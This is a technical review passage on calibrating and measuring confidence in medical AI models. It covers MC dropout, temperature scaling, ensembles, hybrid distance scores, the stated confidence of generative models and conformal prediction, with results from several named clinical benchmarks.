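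In the revised version, Hossain and colleagues dropped the 41% figure, said they had not evaluated MIMIC-III or GPT-class models, and switched off the attention adjustment in every experiment. They had argued earlier that adding temperature scaling would undermine the system's purpose, but the system now includes it. They acknowledge that temperature scaling calibrates as well as their method with less computation. The revised results come from encoder models answering exam and research questions, apart from a small comparison with Qwen2.5.

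Lower confidence is not a benefit in itself, as one of the earlier examples shows. Warfarin does reduce clot formation. GPT-4 produced this statement with almost 100% confidence, and Hossain and colleagues presented a more moderate confidence as an improvement. A warning on a correct statement does not help a pharmacist, who may then pay less attention to the next warning.

### Better calibration without better ranking

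Hossain and colleagues tested PubMedBERT on 3,683 MedMCQA questions with each correction separately and with both.

| Method | ECE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.255 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.081 |
| MC dropout | 0.087 |
| MC dropout and temperature scaling | 0.023 |

MC dropout alone reduced overconfidence about as much as temperature scaling. Removing either part from the full system raised the ECE from 0.023 to more than 0.08. An ECE of 0.023 is about as low as this test can measure, because even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.02 by chance if the 3,683 questions were spread evenly over 15 bins.

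The two corrections probably complement each other, because averaging the dropout passes lowers confidence most on questions where the passes disagree, while temperature scaling applies the same rule to every question.

A more flexible correction of the single pass might also close the remaining gap. In the earlier version's comparison on MedQA, isotonic regression had the lowest ECE of all the methods, including a deep ensemble. A developer who only needs a trustworthy percentage should therefore try Platt scaling or isotonic regression before running repeated passes.

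MC dropout made confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, as the AURC rose from 0.376 for the ordinary model to 0.392. Adding passes reduced this loss but did not remove it. In a separate test, the AURC fell from 0.404 with five passes to 0.387 with 20 and 0.383 with 50.

PubMedBERT answered fewer than half of these questions correctly, so no hospital would let it answer them unsupervised. The result may not hold for a stronger model, which would make fewer and possibly different errors, but it is still a warning for developers. The usual argument for MC dropout is that disagreement between passes exposes mistakes, and here it exposed them no better than a single pass did.

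### Comparing methods at equal coverage

At a fixed confidence threshold, a correction can make a model look safer just by making it defer more cases. In the chest-pain example, the original scores were 0.95, 0.75 and 0.45. With a threshold of 0.7, the clinic accepts 90 of the 100 answers, and 30% of those are wrong. If a correction changes the scores to 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50, the clinic accepts only 60 answers at the same threshold, and 25% of those are wrong.

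The error rate fell because clinicians received 30 more cases. The ranking of the answers did not change, so the original scores would also give a 25% error rate if the clinic accepted only the top 60. To compare two methods fairly, an evaluator has to set a separate threshold for each so that both accept the same share of cases.

Hossain and colleagues' results show practically no difference between temperature scaling and MC dropout in choosing which questions to defer, when the two accept nearly equal shares of questions. With temperature scaling, PubMedBERT accepted 21.7% of the questions (about 799) and got 72.1% of those right. With MC dropout, it accepted 20.0% (about 737) and got 72.3% right. Temperature scaling therefore gave about 43 more right answers and 19 more wrong ones.

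Low coverage also inflates abstention recall, the share of errors that fall among the deferred cases. Suppose a system with PubMedBERT's overall accuracy accepts 10% of the 3,683 questions and gets 82% of those right. About 66 of the 368 accepted answers are wrong. The model makes about 1,970 errors in all, so deferral catches roughly 97% of them. But deferring 90% of the questions at random would catch about 90% of the errors.

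If $c$ is the coverage, $r(c)$ the error rate among accepted answers and $r(1)$ the error rate among all answers, then

$$\text{abstention recall} = 1 - c\,\frac{r(c)}{r(1)}.$$

With random deferral, $r(c)$ equals $r(1)$ on average, so the recall is $1-c$. The next table adds this baseline to the results for the full MedBayes-Lite system at five thresholds on MedMCQA.

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Abstention recall | Recall with random deferral |
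|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.1% | 60.3% | 82.7% | 74.9% |
| 0.6 | 12.2% | 70.8% | 93.8% | 87.8% |
| 0.7 | 6.0% | 80.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% |
| 0.8 | 2.7% | 82.8% | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| 0.9 | 1.0% | 88.1% | 99.8% | 99.0% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the system accepts answers to 60 of every 1,000 questions, and 12 of those answers are wrong. A random selection of 60 would include about 35 wrong answers, so the confidence score does help pick out correct ones. But one in five accepted answers would still be wrong, and clinicians would have to answer the other 940 questions themselves.

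### Unfamiliar questions and models that need no correction

In the revised version's test of distribution shift, the uncorrected model trained on MedMCQA made confident errors on about 21% of the high-severity questions in MedQA-USMLE. The full system cut this to nearly zero and roughly halved the increase in calibration error from MedMCQA to MedQA-USMLE.

These improvements are too large to be explained by chance, but a fair comparison also requires equal coverage. A system that lowers nearly all its confidence scores below the 0.8 cut-off will make almost no confident errors, even if its scores are no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

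In the dropout test on MedMCQA, harmful overconfident errors fell from 2.4% of answers at a dropout rate of 0.1 to 1.0% at 0.2, 0.2% at 0.3 and zero at 0.5, the rate that ruined the model's accuracy. Coverage at the 0.7 threshold fell from 34% to 20%, 8% and zero over the same rates.

Lower confidence on unfamiliar questions is still useful if clinicians see the number. A physician who reads "55%" beside a wrong diagnosis is more likely to question it than one who reads "95%". But the fall from 21% is weak evidence that MC dropout identifies wrong answers. The evidence would be stronger if MC dropout let through fewer high-severity errors than temperature scaling when both methods accepted the same number of MedQA questions.

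The system did not help on PubMedQA, where the models were already fairly well calibrated. This is expected, because the method mainly lowers confidence.

### Deep ensembles

Deep ensembles ranked errors better than MC dropout in Hossain and colleagues' tests. Each model in an ensemble is trained separately, with a different random seed that changes the classifier's starting weights or the order of the training cases. The models can therefore learn different patterns. One might associate a cough and weight loss with tuberculosis, while another relies more on the patient's smoking history. MC dropout's versions all come from one set of trained weights, so they are more likely to share the same mistakes.

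Ensembles of clinical encoders are less diverse than one might expect. In the earlier version, all five copies started from the same pre-trained Bio_ClinicalBERT and differed only in their fine-tuning. If pre-training taught the model to misread an abbreviation, all five copies may make the same wrong diagnosis.

Stochastic weight averaging Gaussian (SWAG) is similar to an ensemble but needs fewer computing resources. It records how the weights move during one training run, fits a bell-shaped distribution to them, and draws new sets of weights from it at prediction time. With ten draws, SWAG took 104 ms per prediction and 0.98 GB of memory, against 60 ms and 0.43 GB for ten dropout passes. Like an ensemble, it is hard to add to a finished model, because the developer needs the weights from during training.

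### Hospital records and mental-health texts

Exam questions are a poor substitute for hospital notes, and MC dropout has done better on at least one task based on real records. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned transformers for several such tasks in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*. One task is to predict death from MIMIC-III notes. Another is to label MIMIC-IV records using the 50 most common diagnosis codes, with about five codes per record. A third is to choose one of 363 diagnoses for each outpatient visit, using nine million records from a large European city.

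They ran 20 passes with dropout active in every layer that has it, because earlier work had found a benefit over the ordinary model only in that setting. To compare methods, they deferred the most uncertain cases in steps, up to half of the total, and measured the area $A$ under the resulting curve. They then rescaled it:

$$A_{\text{norm}} = \frac{A - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}.$$

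A score of 0 means the model does no better than deferring at random, 1 means it defers all its errors first, and a negative score means it does worse than random.

| Uncertainty score | Death | Outpatient diagnosis | Diagnosis codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, one pass | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| MC dropout, top averaged probability | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.23 |
| MC dropout, variance of the passes | 0.49 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
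| MC dropout, mutual information | 0.49 | 0.33 | −0.12 |

On the mortality task, MC dropout raised the score from 0.38 to 0.49, the best result of any method. Scores varied by only about 0.01 between five separately trained models, so the gain was consistent. Recalibration by temperature scaling could not have produced this gain, because it doesn't change the order of the patients when there are only two outcomes. This is the best evidence that MC dropout can find errors that a recalibrated single pass misses.

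The size of the gain is less certain, because another figure for the same task looks wrong. Ranking patients by the entropy of a single pass gave a score of −0.27. With two outcomes, entropy and top probability always put patients in the same order, so both should score 0.38. The two scores agree on all five mental-health datasets. Someone should rerun the single-pass baseline for mortality before relying on the exact improvement.

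The outpatient results depended on how the researchers summarised the passes. The averaged probability scored slightly better than a single pass. The variance and the mutual information scored worse, probably because many visits are ambiguous among 363 diagnoses and neither score flags an ambiguous case when the passes agree. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained only one model on this large dataset, so it is unclear whether retraining would reproduce the gain from 0.40 to 0.44.

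On the coding task, all three MC dropout scores were worse than random deferral. They measured success with the F1 score, which counts correct codes (TP), wrongly added codes (FP) and missed codes (FN) over all accepted records:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}.$$

They do not explain the failure, but averaging variance across many labels may account for it. Suppose that one complicated patient has eight codes, and the model finds seven and adds one wrong code. Another patient has two codes, and the model finds one. Together the two records have an F1 score of 0.84. The model treats more codes as plausible for the complicated record, so that record's average variance across the 50 codes is probably higher. Deferring it leaves only the simpler record, and the F1 score drops to 0.67.

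The five mental-health datasets contain Russian essays, letters, picture descriptions and social-media posts, which the models classified for depression or anxiety. MC dropout did not clearly help or harm. With the averaged probability, it scored 0.43 on essays about depression, compared with 0.53 for a single pass, and 0.08 on social-media posts, compared with 0.01. On one anxiety dataset, both methods were worse than random, at about −0.28. These differences mean little because each dataset covers only 190 to 557 people and scores often varied by 0.1 to 0.3 between training runs. Several of the models also classified fewer than 60% of the texts correctly, so their confidence had little basis.

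### HUQ-2, a hybrid that needs one pass

Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested methods that look for unfamiliar cases without repeating the prediction. A transformer turns each note into a list of numbers just before its final classification step. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far this list, $h(x)$, lies from the centre $\mu_k$ of the nearest class in the training data:

$$U_{\text{MD}}(x) = \min_k\,(h(x)-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_k).$$

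The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the training cases spread around their centres, so a difference counts for more in a direction where those cases vary little. A patient with a tropical infection might be far from every centre in a model trained on Boston patients, even if the classifier gives one label a probability of 99%.

Distance alone misses ambiguous cases. A note that fits two common diseases equally well can lie close to the training data. On outpatient visits, the Mahalanobis distance scored −0.06, slightly worse than random. HUQ-2, the second version of their hybrid uncertainty quantification method, therefore combines a distance with the top probability of the ordinary prediction. It ranks cases on each measure. With $e$ for a case's rank by distance, $a$ for its rank by ambiguity and $N$ for the number of reference cases, the score is

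$$U_{\text{HUQ-2}} = (1-\alpha)\,e^2\left(1-\frac{a}{cN}\right) + \alpha\,a^2\left(1-\frac{e}{cN}\right).$$

The developer uses labelled validation cases to choose $\alpha$, the balance between the two measures, and $c$, which is 1, 2 or 3. The squares give priority to cases that are extreme on one measure. If $N$ is 100, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 2, a patient who ranks 90th for unfamiliarity and 20th for ambiguity scores 3,755. A patient who ranks 60th on both measures scores 2,520, despite having a higher average rank. The clinician would therefore see the unfamiliar patient first.

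HUQ-2 with the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.47 on mortality, close to MC dropout's 0.49, and 0.34 on diagnosis coding, where MC dropout failed. On outpatient visits it scored 0.40, no better than the ordinary model. The original hybrid with a different distance measure had the best outpatient score, 0.47. With this method, deferring the most uncertain 40% of visits raised accuracy by 15%.

A hybrid score takes little computation once the developer has stored the class centres and the spread of the training data. Its weakness is that there are many versions to choose from. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared six hybrids, and the best one differed between tasks. A hospital that picks the hybrid with the best test results will overestimate how well it will do on new patients. Vazhentsev and colleagues also acknowledge that none of the methods guarantees high uncertainty on wrong predictions.

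### Deferring one code instead of the whole record

A model that assigns diagnosis codes can make a confident prediction for diabetes and an uncertain one for kidney failure in the same record, so Vazhentsev and colleagues tested deferring individual codes. If the model gives code $i$ a probability $p_i$, the code's uncertainty is $1-\max(p_i, 1-p_i)$, which takes only one pass through the model to compute. A code with a probability of 0.55 has an uncertainty of 0.45, while codes at 0.02 and 0.98 both have an uncertainty of 0.02.

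Deferring uncertain codes raised accuracy far more than deferring whole records. But accuracy is a lenient measure here, because with 50 possible codes and about five in each record, a model that never assigned any code would be right on about 90% of its decisions. The F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly leaving out codes, improved clearly when the system deferred 10% of the code decisions but dropped sharply at higher rates.

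Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute the drop to poor calibration of the individual codes. If the model gives a rare disease a probability of only 0.6 even when the patient clearly has it, a threshold shared across codes will defer most of its correct detections of that disease. Calibrating each code separately might help, but getting enough positive cases for rare codes would require many more records.

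The two ways of deferring cases in this comparison can create different amounts of work at the same coverage. Deferring 10% of whole records leaves 90% of records unreviewed, whereas deferring 10% of code decisions means an average of five per record, so a clinical coder might have to open almost every file. Deferring individual codes is worthwhile if checking five highlighted codes is much quicker than coding a record from the beginning, but Vazhentsev and colleagues did not test this.

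### Brain tumours on MRI

Results from medical imaging also vary. In a chest X-ray study from Aachen, the error-detection AUROC rose only from 0.74 to 0.77. *Confidence is Not Reliability* (Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher values for MC dropout on networks that outline brain tumours, but a serious problem did not show up in those values.

The study tested two convolutional networks, not transformers, on MRI scans of 126 patients. Each network gives every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, a probability of belonging to the whole tumour, its core or the enhancing tumour. The enhancing part takes up contrast dye, and physicians use it to judge treatment response and guide biopsies. One network, SegResNet, was pre-trained and had dropout added only at prediction time, while the other, UNet-Res, was trained with dropout from the start.

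Entropy over 20 passes detected errors with an AUROC of 0.977 for SegResNet and 0.975 for UNet-Res. These figures are high partly because most of a scan is easy background. Each scan had about 2.1 million voxels, so roughly 50,000 correct voxels still rank as more uncertain than a typical wrong one, which makes it impractical for a radiologist to review the scan voxel by voxel in order of uncertainty.

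Wong and colleagues measured how accurately the two networks outlined the enhancing tumour with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined size. SegResNet scored 0.918 and UNet-Res 0.714, yet UNet-Res had an average entropy of only 0.054 in that region, compared with 0.336 for SegResNet. UNet-Res's entropy was as low for patients whose enhancing tumour it outlined badly as for those it outlined well, so entropy across the passes did not help identify the bad outlines.

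UNet-Res also had an ECE of 0.915 on the enhancing tumour, but this figure is not comparable with other ECE values because Wong and colleagues counted voxels with a predicted probability of 0.1 or less only if they were tumour. Those voxels therefore have a gap of almost 1 between prediction and truth, however good the network is. At higher probabilities, about 40% of the voxels were tumour whatever the network predicted, so the gap could not exceed about 0.6. An average of 0.915 would mean that around four fifths of the counted voxels were tumour with a predicted probability of 0.1 or less, which is hard to reconcile with a Dice score of 0.714. The near-zero entropy is better evidence of overconfidence.

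Averaging uncertainty over each patient was more useful. For SegResNet, the quarter of patients with the lowest entropy had a median Dice score of 0.925 for the whole tumour, and the quarter with the highest had 0.835. A radiology department could check the high-entropy group first. But a threshold chosen for one network would not suit the other. SegResNet's average entropy for the whole tumour was 0.296, while UNet-Res outlined one patient's tumour badly, with a Dice score of 0.552, at an entropy of only 0.179. A threshold of 0.2 would flag a SegResNet patient with average entropy but miss this UNet-Res failure.

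Wong and colleagues did not compare MC dropout with the entropy of a single pass, temperature scaling or an ensemble. A single pass might have flagged the same difficult patients, so their triage result supports using uncertainty in general more than it supports using repeated passes.

### When the extra passes are worth it

For an encoder model, computing time is rarely the main obstacle to MC dropout. At the speeds Hossain and colleagues measured, running 20 passes instead of one adds about 15 minutes for 10,000 discharge summaries, while clinicians need 83 hours to review 1,000 of those summaries at five minutes each. The extra passes would be justified if they helped clinicians catch even a few more errors in that time. The greater risk is that MC dropout makes the review list worse, as it did slightly on MedMCQA and clearly on diagnosis coding.

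MC dropout is a reasonable candidate when the model was trained with dropout and predicts a single outcome, such as death in hospital. It can also help if the displayed confidence is still wrong after a simpler correction. It is a poor choice for deferring whole records with many diagnosis codes. It is also a poor choice for models that are already well calibrated, unless a local test shows better ranking. A developer who can train five copies of the model should include an ensemble in the test, and a developer who still has the training data should include a distance-based or hybrid score.

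The test should use local cases and set each method's threshold so that it defers as many cases as the clinicians can review. Suppose a model makes 160 errors on 1,000 patients and clinicians can review 200 of them. MC dropout catches 80 errors, including 25 that the corrected single pass misses, and the single pass catches 70, including 15 that MC dropout misses. The 95% interval for the difference of 10 runs from about −2 to 22, so the gain could be due to chance. With 4,000 patients and the same proportions, MC dropout would catch 40 more errors than the single pass, with an interval from about 15 to 65.

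## Getting a usable confidence from generative models

A hospital that uses a commercial chat model usually sees only the model's text. It cannot run the model with random units switched off, and the developer may have trained the model without dropout. Five other signals can supply a confidence score, and they differ in the access they need and their cost per case.

| Signal | Access needed | Cost per case |
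|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Token probabilities | One answer |
| Self-consistency | Text only | Often 5 to 20 answers |
| Semantic entropy | Text only | The same answers, plus comparisons of their meaning |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few extra tokens or one short extra request |
| Classifier on internal states | The model's internal numbers, plus labelled cases for training | One answer |

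Any of these scores can be miscalibrated, so the hospital still has to check its chosen score on labelled cases and may need to correct it, for instance with Platt scaling.

### Answer-token probability

For a multiple-choice question, the developer tells the model to reply with only a letter and has the software return that letter's probability. Many interfaces return the logarithm, so a value of −0.105 means a probability of $e^{-0.105}$, or 0.90.

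Bentegeac and colleagues used this probability as the interface returned it. For GPT-4o on 2,522 American exam questions, its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.87, against 0.70 for stated confidence. At the cut-off that best separated right from wrong answers, a clinic would accept about 72% of the answers, of which 98% were right, and defer the other 28%, which contained about 87% of the errors. With stated confidence at its own best cut-off, the clinic would defer more answers (38%) and catch fewer of the errors (74%).

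These figures are slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose each cut-off on the same questions they used to test it. GPT-4o's best cut-off rounded to 100%, so software that displays whole percentages would hide useful differences, such as that between 99.6% and 99.9%.

The signal is weaker outside this setting. On exam questions from mainland China, the AUROC for Phi-3-Mini, a small model, was only 0.56. In free text, the probability of one diagnosis is split among its different wordings. Written reasoning before the answer is also a problem, because once the reasoning has concluded that the answer is C, the model is almost certain to output C, however poor the reasoning was.

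The main obstacle to using token probabilities is getting access to them. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their interfaces did not provide token probabilities at the time, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5. The evidence for token probabilities as a confidence signal therefore comes from older models, of which GPT-4o is the strongest.

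### Agreement among repeated answers

Self-consistency needs only text. The software asks the same question $N$ times, counts how often each answer $k$ appears, and uses the share of the most common one as the confidence:

$$C = \max_k \frac{n_k}{N}.$$

If seven of ten sampled answers are appendicitis, the confidence is 70%. The software must sample tokens according to their probabilities, because always picking the most probable token would give nearly the same answer every time. Ten samples give a rough estimate. If the model would answer appendicitis 70% of the time in the long run, the standard error is 14 percentage points with ten samples and 10 points with 20.

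Counting works for option letters but not for free text, where ten answers may use ten different wordings. Semantic entropy solves this by grouping the answers by meaning. A second model compares pairs of answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If $q_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$, then

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_g q_g \log q_g.$$

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers about a patient with chest pain. Six mean a heart attack, three mean a clot in the lung and one means a torn aorta. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. Grouping the answers by meaning gives 0.90, which reflects only the disagreement over the diagnosis.

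Comparing the answers adds computation, since ten answers form 45 pairs, and can introduce errors. For example, "bacterial pneumonia" implies "pneumonia" but not the reverse, so a test that requires implication in both directions separates two answers that a clinician might treat as one. The result is an entropy rather than a probability, so the developer also has to fit a rule that converts it to a confidence.

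Agreement can rise without a gain in accuracy. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, models estimated where in the brain a patient's seizures began. A self-consistency prompt raised their average confidence by 35% over a plain prompt, but the paper warns that high confidence does not guarantee a correct answer.

### Stated confidence

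The easiest method is to ask the model to rate its own confidence as a number. Bentegeac and colleagues asked for the answer and the confidence in the same reply. Boie and colleagues first asked for an answer with an explanation, then sent it back in a second request and asked the model to rate its "uncertainty" from 0 to 100, where 100 meant certain. Differences between models may therefore partly reflect how each one handled that wording.

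The confidence number a model gives may contain almost no information. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* tested three older models on 2,298 children's wrist X-rays. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. No correction can help, because any rule that replaces 90 with a better number would give nearly every answer that same number. GPT-4o mostly gave high numbers when it reported a fracture and low ones when it did not, so the number merely repeated its answer.

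### Classifiers trained on internal states

With an open-weight model, the developer can train a small classifier to predict whether an answer is right. The model answers several hundred questions with known answers. For each one, the software stores the list of numbers $h$ that one of the model's layers produces at the last token, along with whether the answer was right. A logistic regression then learns the weights $w$ and $b$:

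$$P(\text{right} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}.$$

Running the classifier on a new case takes almost no time, because the model has already computed $h$. But the classifier can overfit when training data is limited. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B produces 3,584 numbers per token, so a classifier trained on 500 questions has about seven weights per question and can fit the training answers perfectly without learning anything that applies to new questions. Penalizing large weights reduces this risk, but the developer still needs to test the classifier on separate questions.

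These classifiers can also fail when the writing style or medical specialty changes. Platt scaling only partly corrected the calibration of the medical linear probes tested across such changes. A hospital that updates its model must retrain the classifier, because the new version's internal numbers will have different meanings.

### Three signals on one small model

Hossain and colleagues compared self-consistency, semantic entropy and stated confidence on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 200 questions from each dataset. In the table, a harmful error is a wrong answer to a high-severity question, given with a confidence of at least 0.8.

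| Dataset and signal | Accuracy | ECE | Harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, self-consistency | 52.5% | 0.445 | 36.0% |
| PubMedQA, semantic entropy | 52.5% | 0.417 | 34.5% |
| PubMedQA, stated confidence | 65.0% | 0.167 | 11.0% |
| MedQA, self-consistency | 68.5% | 0.307 | 26.5% |
| MedQA, stated confidence | 69.0% | 0.167 | 26.0% |
| MedMCQA, self-consistency | 49.5% | 0.484 | 11.5% |
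| MedMCQA, stated confidence | 48.0% | 0.355 | 12.5% |

Self-consistency did badly because the samples agreed on wrong answers. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, the average agreement was the accuracy plus the ECE, which comes to 97% on PubMedQA, 98% on MedMCQA and 99% on MedQA. Semantic entropy could hardly do better on PubMedQA because the only possible answers were yes, no and maybe, so grouping them by meaning produced the same three groups as grouping them by wording.

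Stated confidence had a much lower ECE than agreement between samples, but on PubMedQA part of that gain came from better answers. Accuracy was 12.5 points higher when the prompt asked for a confidence, which by itself would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. On MedQA, where accuracy was almost equal, the ECE fell by nearly half, but harmful errors stayed at 26%. The average stated confidence there was probably about 0.86, lower than the agreement between samples but still above the cut-off of 0.8.

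The model's uncertainty ranked errors fairly well on PubMedQA, with an error-detection AUROC of 0.78 (95% interval roughly 0.72 to 0.84, 200 questions). A correction fitted on held-out questions could therefore turn this uncertainty into a useful confidence despite its very poor ECE, but it could not distinguish between questions on which every sample agrees.

Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. There is still no standard way to measure a language model's confidence, according to *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, which compares stated confidence, agreement between answers and hybrid methods. Developers should therefore test both agreement and stated confidence on their own model and task.

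### Stated confidence in recent models

In the exam test by Boie and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average ECE, at 0.060, just below GPT-5's 0.063. GPT-4o had the highest, at 0.127. ECE varied more by specialty than by model. Averaged over the six models, it was 0.041 for skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

Each of those averages combines results from only 100 questions per specialty, and such small samples inflate the ECE. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time would have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance if its answers fell evenly into four bins. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 may therefore be better calibrated than their figures suggest, but chance cannot explain GPT-4o's result.

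Google's Gemini models show that a model's calibration on one task predicts little about its calibration on another. Gemini 2.5 was overconfident on exam questions, but *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only moderate confidence on hip impingement, even when it was right. In the same study, GPT-5's confidence rose with its accuracy, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gave high confidence to conclusions it had reached by faulty reasoning.

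In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, a study of heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. Its Brier score of 0.40 implies that it was wrong on nearly half the tracings. ChatGPT had a better Brier score, 0.23, and lower average confidence, at 75.1% when it was right and 72.7% when it was wrong. But that 2.4-point gap would not help a cardiologist choose which tracings to check.

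*DDX-TRACE* (2026) asks models that read both images and text for four possible diagnoses with probabilities. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest scores for matching confidence to the quality of the diagnoses, at 0.53 and 0.50. Several open-weight and medically adapted models scored below zero, so medical training evidently does not guarantee sensible confidence. These models often included a plausible diagnosis but put too much probability on the alternatives.

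Underconfidence can also cause a high ECE. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* compared Claude Opus 4.7 with Gemini Pro 3 on blistering diseases of the mouth. Claude's ECE was 0.251 and Gemini's was 0.083, yet their Brier scores for the chosen diagnosis were almost equal, at 0.104 and 0.109. A model that is right 96% of the time and always reports 71% confidence would have an ECE of 0.25 and a Brier score of 0.10, so Claude was probably right far more often than its confidence implied. If its low-confidence cases went to a specialist, this underconfidence would waste time more than it would endanger patients.

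*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general test of 15 models on 200 questions, also found underconfidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, although its stated confidence was consistently too low. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated.

*Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant correlation between confidence and accuracy for ChatGPT-5 (−0.09) or Gemini 2.5 (−0.07). The reported p-values correspond to a sample of about 100 questions, which is too small to rule out a weak positive correlation.

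None of these studies measured confidence in the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Their best results are reasons to test stated confidence on a current model, and a hospital should not assume that a new release has the same strengths or weaknesses as the last one.

### When the right answer or a key fact is missing

Exam questions normally supply all the facts and include the right answer, which makes confidence easier to get right than it would be in a clinic. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani and colleagues changed both conditions, at least nominally, for GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They asked each model for an answer and a confidence, using the same 500 MedMCQA questions throughout.

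One experiment added warnings to the prompt, ranging from a mild note that some clinical details might be incomplete to a strong warning that the information might be insufficient to diagnose with certainty. Accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4o's accuracy went from 78.4% without a warning to 80.4% with the strongest one, and its average confidence fell from 90.9% to 89.5%. Mistral answered about half the questions correctly under every condition, with a confidence of at least 97%.

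The warnings removed no clinical facts, and the models answered about as well as before, so a calibrated model should have kept its confidence steady. The researchers instead interpret the steady confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty. Mistral's confidence was already far too high before any warning.

The other experiment replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that as the right answer. The table compares average confidence on the original and altered questions. "Confident errors" is the percentage of all altered questions that were answered wrongly with a confidence above 0.8.

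| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidence, original | Confidence, altered | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.9% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 90.9% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 90.1% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 90.8% | 97.0% | 82.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 chose a wrong diagnosis or treatment more often than GPT-4o did, but its confidence fell by 12 points, and it made fewer than half as many confident errors. A system that defers answers below 80% confidence would therefore have let through fewer of GPT-5's mistakes than of GPT-4o's. Llama 3 became more confident when no listed answer was right. Its stated confidence averaged 97%, while its answer-token probability averaged 28%, close to an even split among four options.

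The wording of the new option, "insufficient information", probably lowered the abstention rates. The question still contained all the information needed to answer it, and only the correct option was missing. A model that worked out the correct diagnosis would have had good reason to reject "insufficient information" as false, and might then have picked the closest remaining option. "None of the above" would have been a fairer test. The confidence figures are harder to excuse, because 97% confidence in a wrong option is misleading whatever the alternatives were.

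Removing real facts is a more direct test, and few studies of medical confidence have done it. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks measured confidence only with complete information. Hossain and colleagues deleted key evidence from 300 MedMCQA questions before giving them to their MC dropout system. The system changed 19% of its answers, but its average confidence fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Altering a laboratory value or other number changed 14% of the answers but did not change confidence.

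Generative models have a similar weakness in psychiatry. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) supplies information about a patient in stages and records whether a model diagnoses, asks for more information or abstains. The frontier models made the most accurate diagnoses but often made them too early, and these early diagnoses were less accurate than those made with enough information. Prompting models to be cautious replaced premature diagnoses with needless abstentions.

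*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tests newer models on questions about health records. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.76 on questions whose answer was yes and 0.67 on each of two classes labelled "lack" and "amb", presumably for missing and ambiguous evidence. Kimi-K2.7-Code scored 0.74 on yes but only 0.35 on "lack". These scores measure answers, not confidence, but they suggest that recognising a gap in the record is still harder for some models than reading what it contains.

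Disagreement among physicians creates another kind of uncertainty. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) describes an Israeli study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that tested six models on cases where guidelines advise against a test or treatment. The study built 225 scenarios from 15 recommendations, according to the Hebrew article *Language Models Only Rarely Recommend Unnecessary Tests* (Blizovsky, 2026). The models recommended unnecessary care in 5.4% of cases overall, but the rate was 28.3% for electrocardiograms in low-risk patients and 42.8% for ultrasound of small thyroid nodules, two areas where medical guidance is disputed. If the scenarios were spread evenly over the recommendations, those two topics produced almost 90% of the unnecessary advice.

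The study suggests a limit to repeated sampling, although it did not measure confidence. On identical cases, the rate of unnecessary recommendations ranged from below 10% for some chatbots to 80% for others. One model might recommend the same scan in all ten samples, and so appear certain, while a competing model recommends against it. Comparing models from different companies might reveal such disagreements, but it would require paying for several subscriptions.

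### Conformal prediction

The signals described so far attach a number to one answer. Conformal prediction uses such numbers to build a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any model that scores every option, and the scores do not need to be calibrated.

The developer first runs the model on $n$ labelled calibration questions. For each question, the software computes how little probability the model gave to the correct option $y_i$:

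$$s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i).$$

The developer then chooses an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat{q}$. For a new question, the answer set contains every option that scores no worse than the threshold:

$$\mathcal{C}(x) = \{k : 1-p_k(x) \le \hat{q}\}.$$

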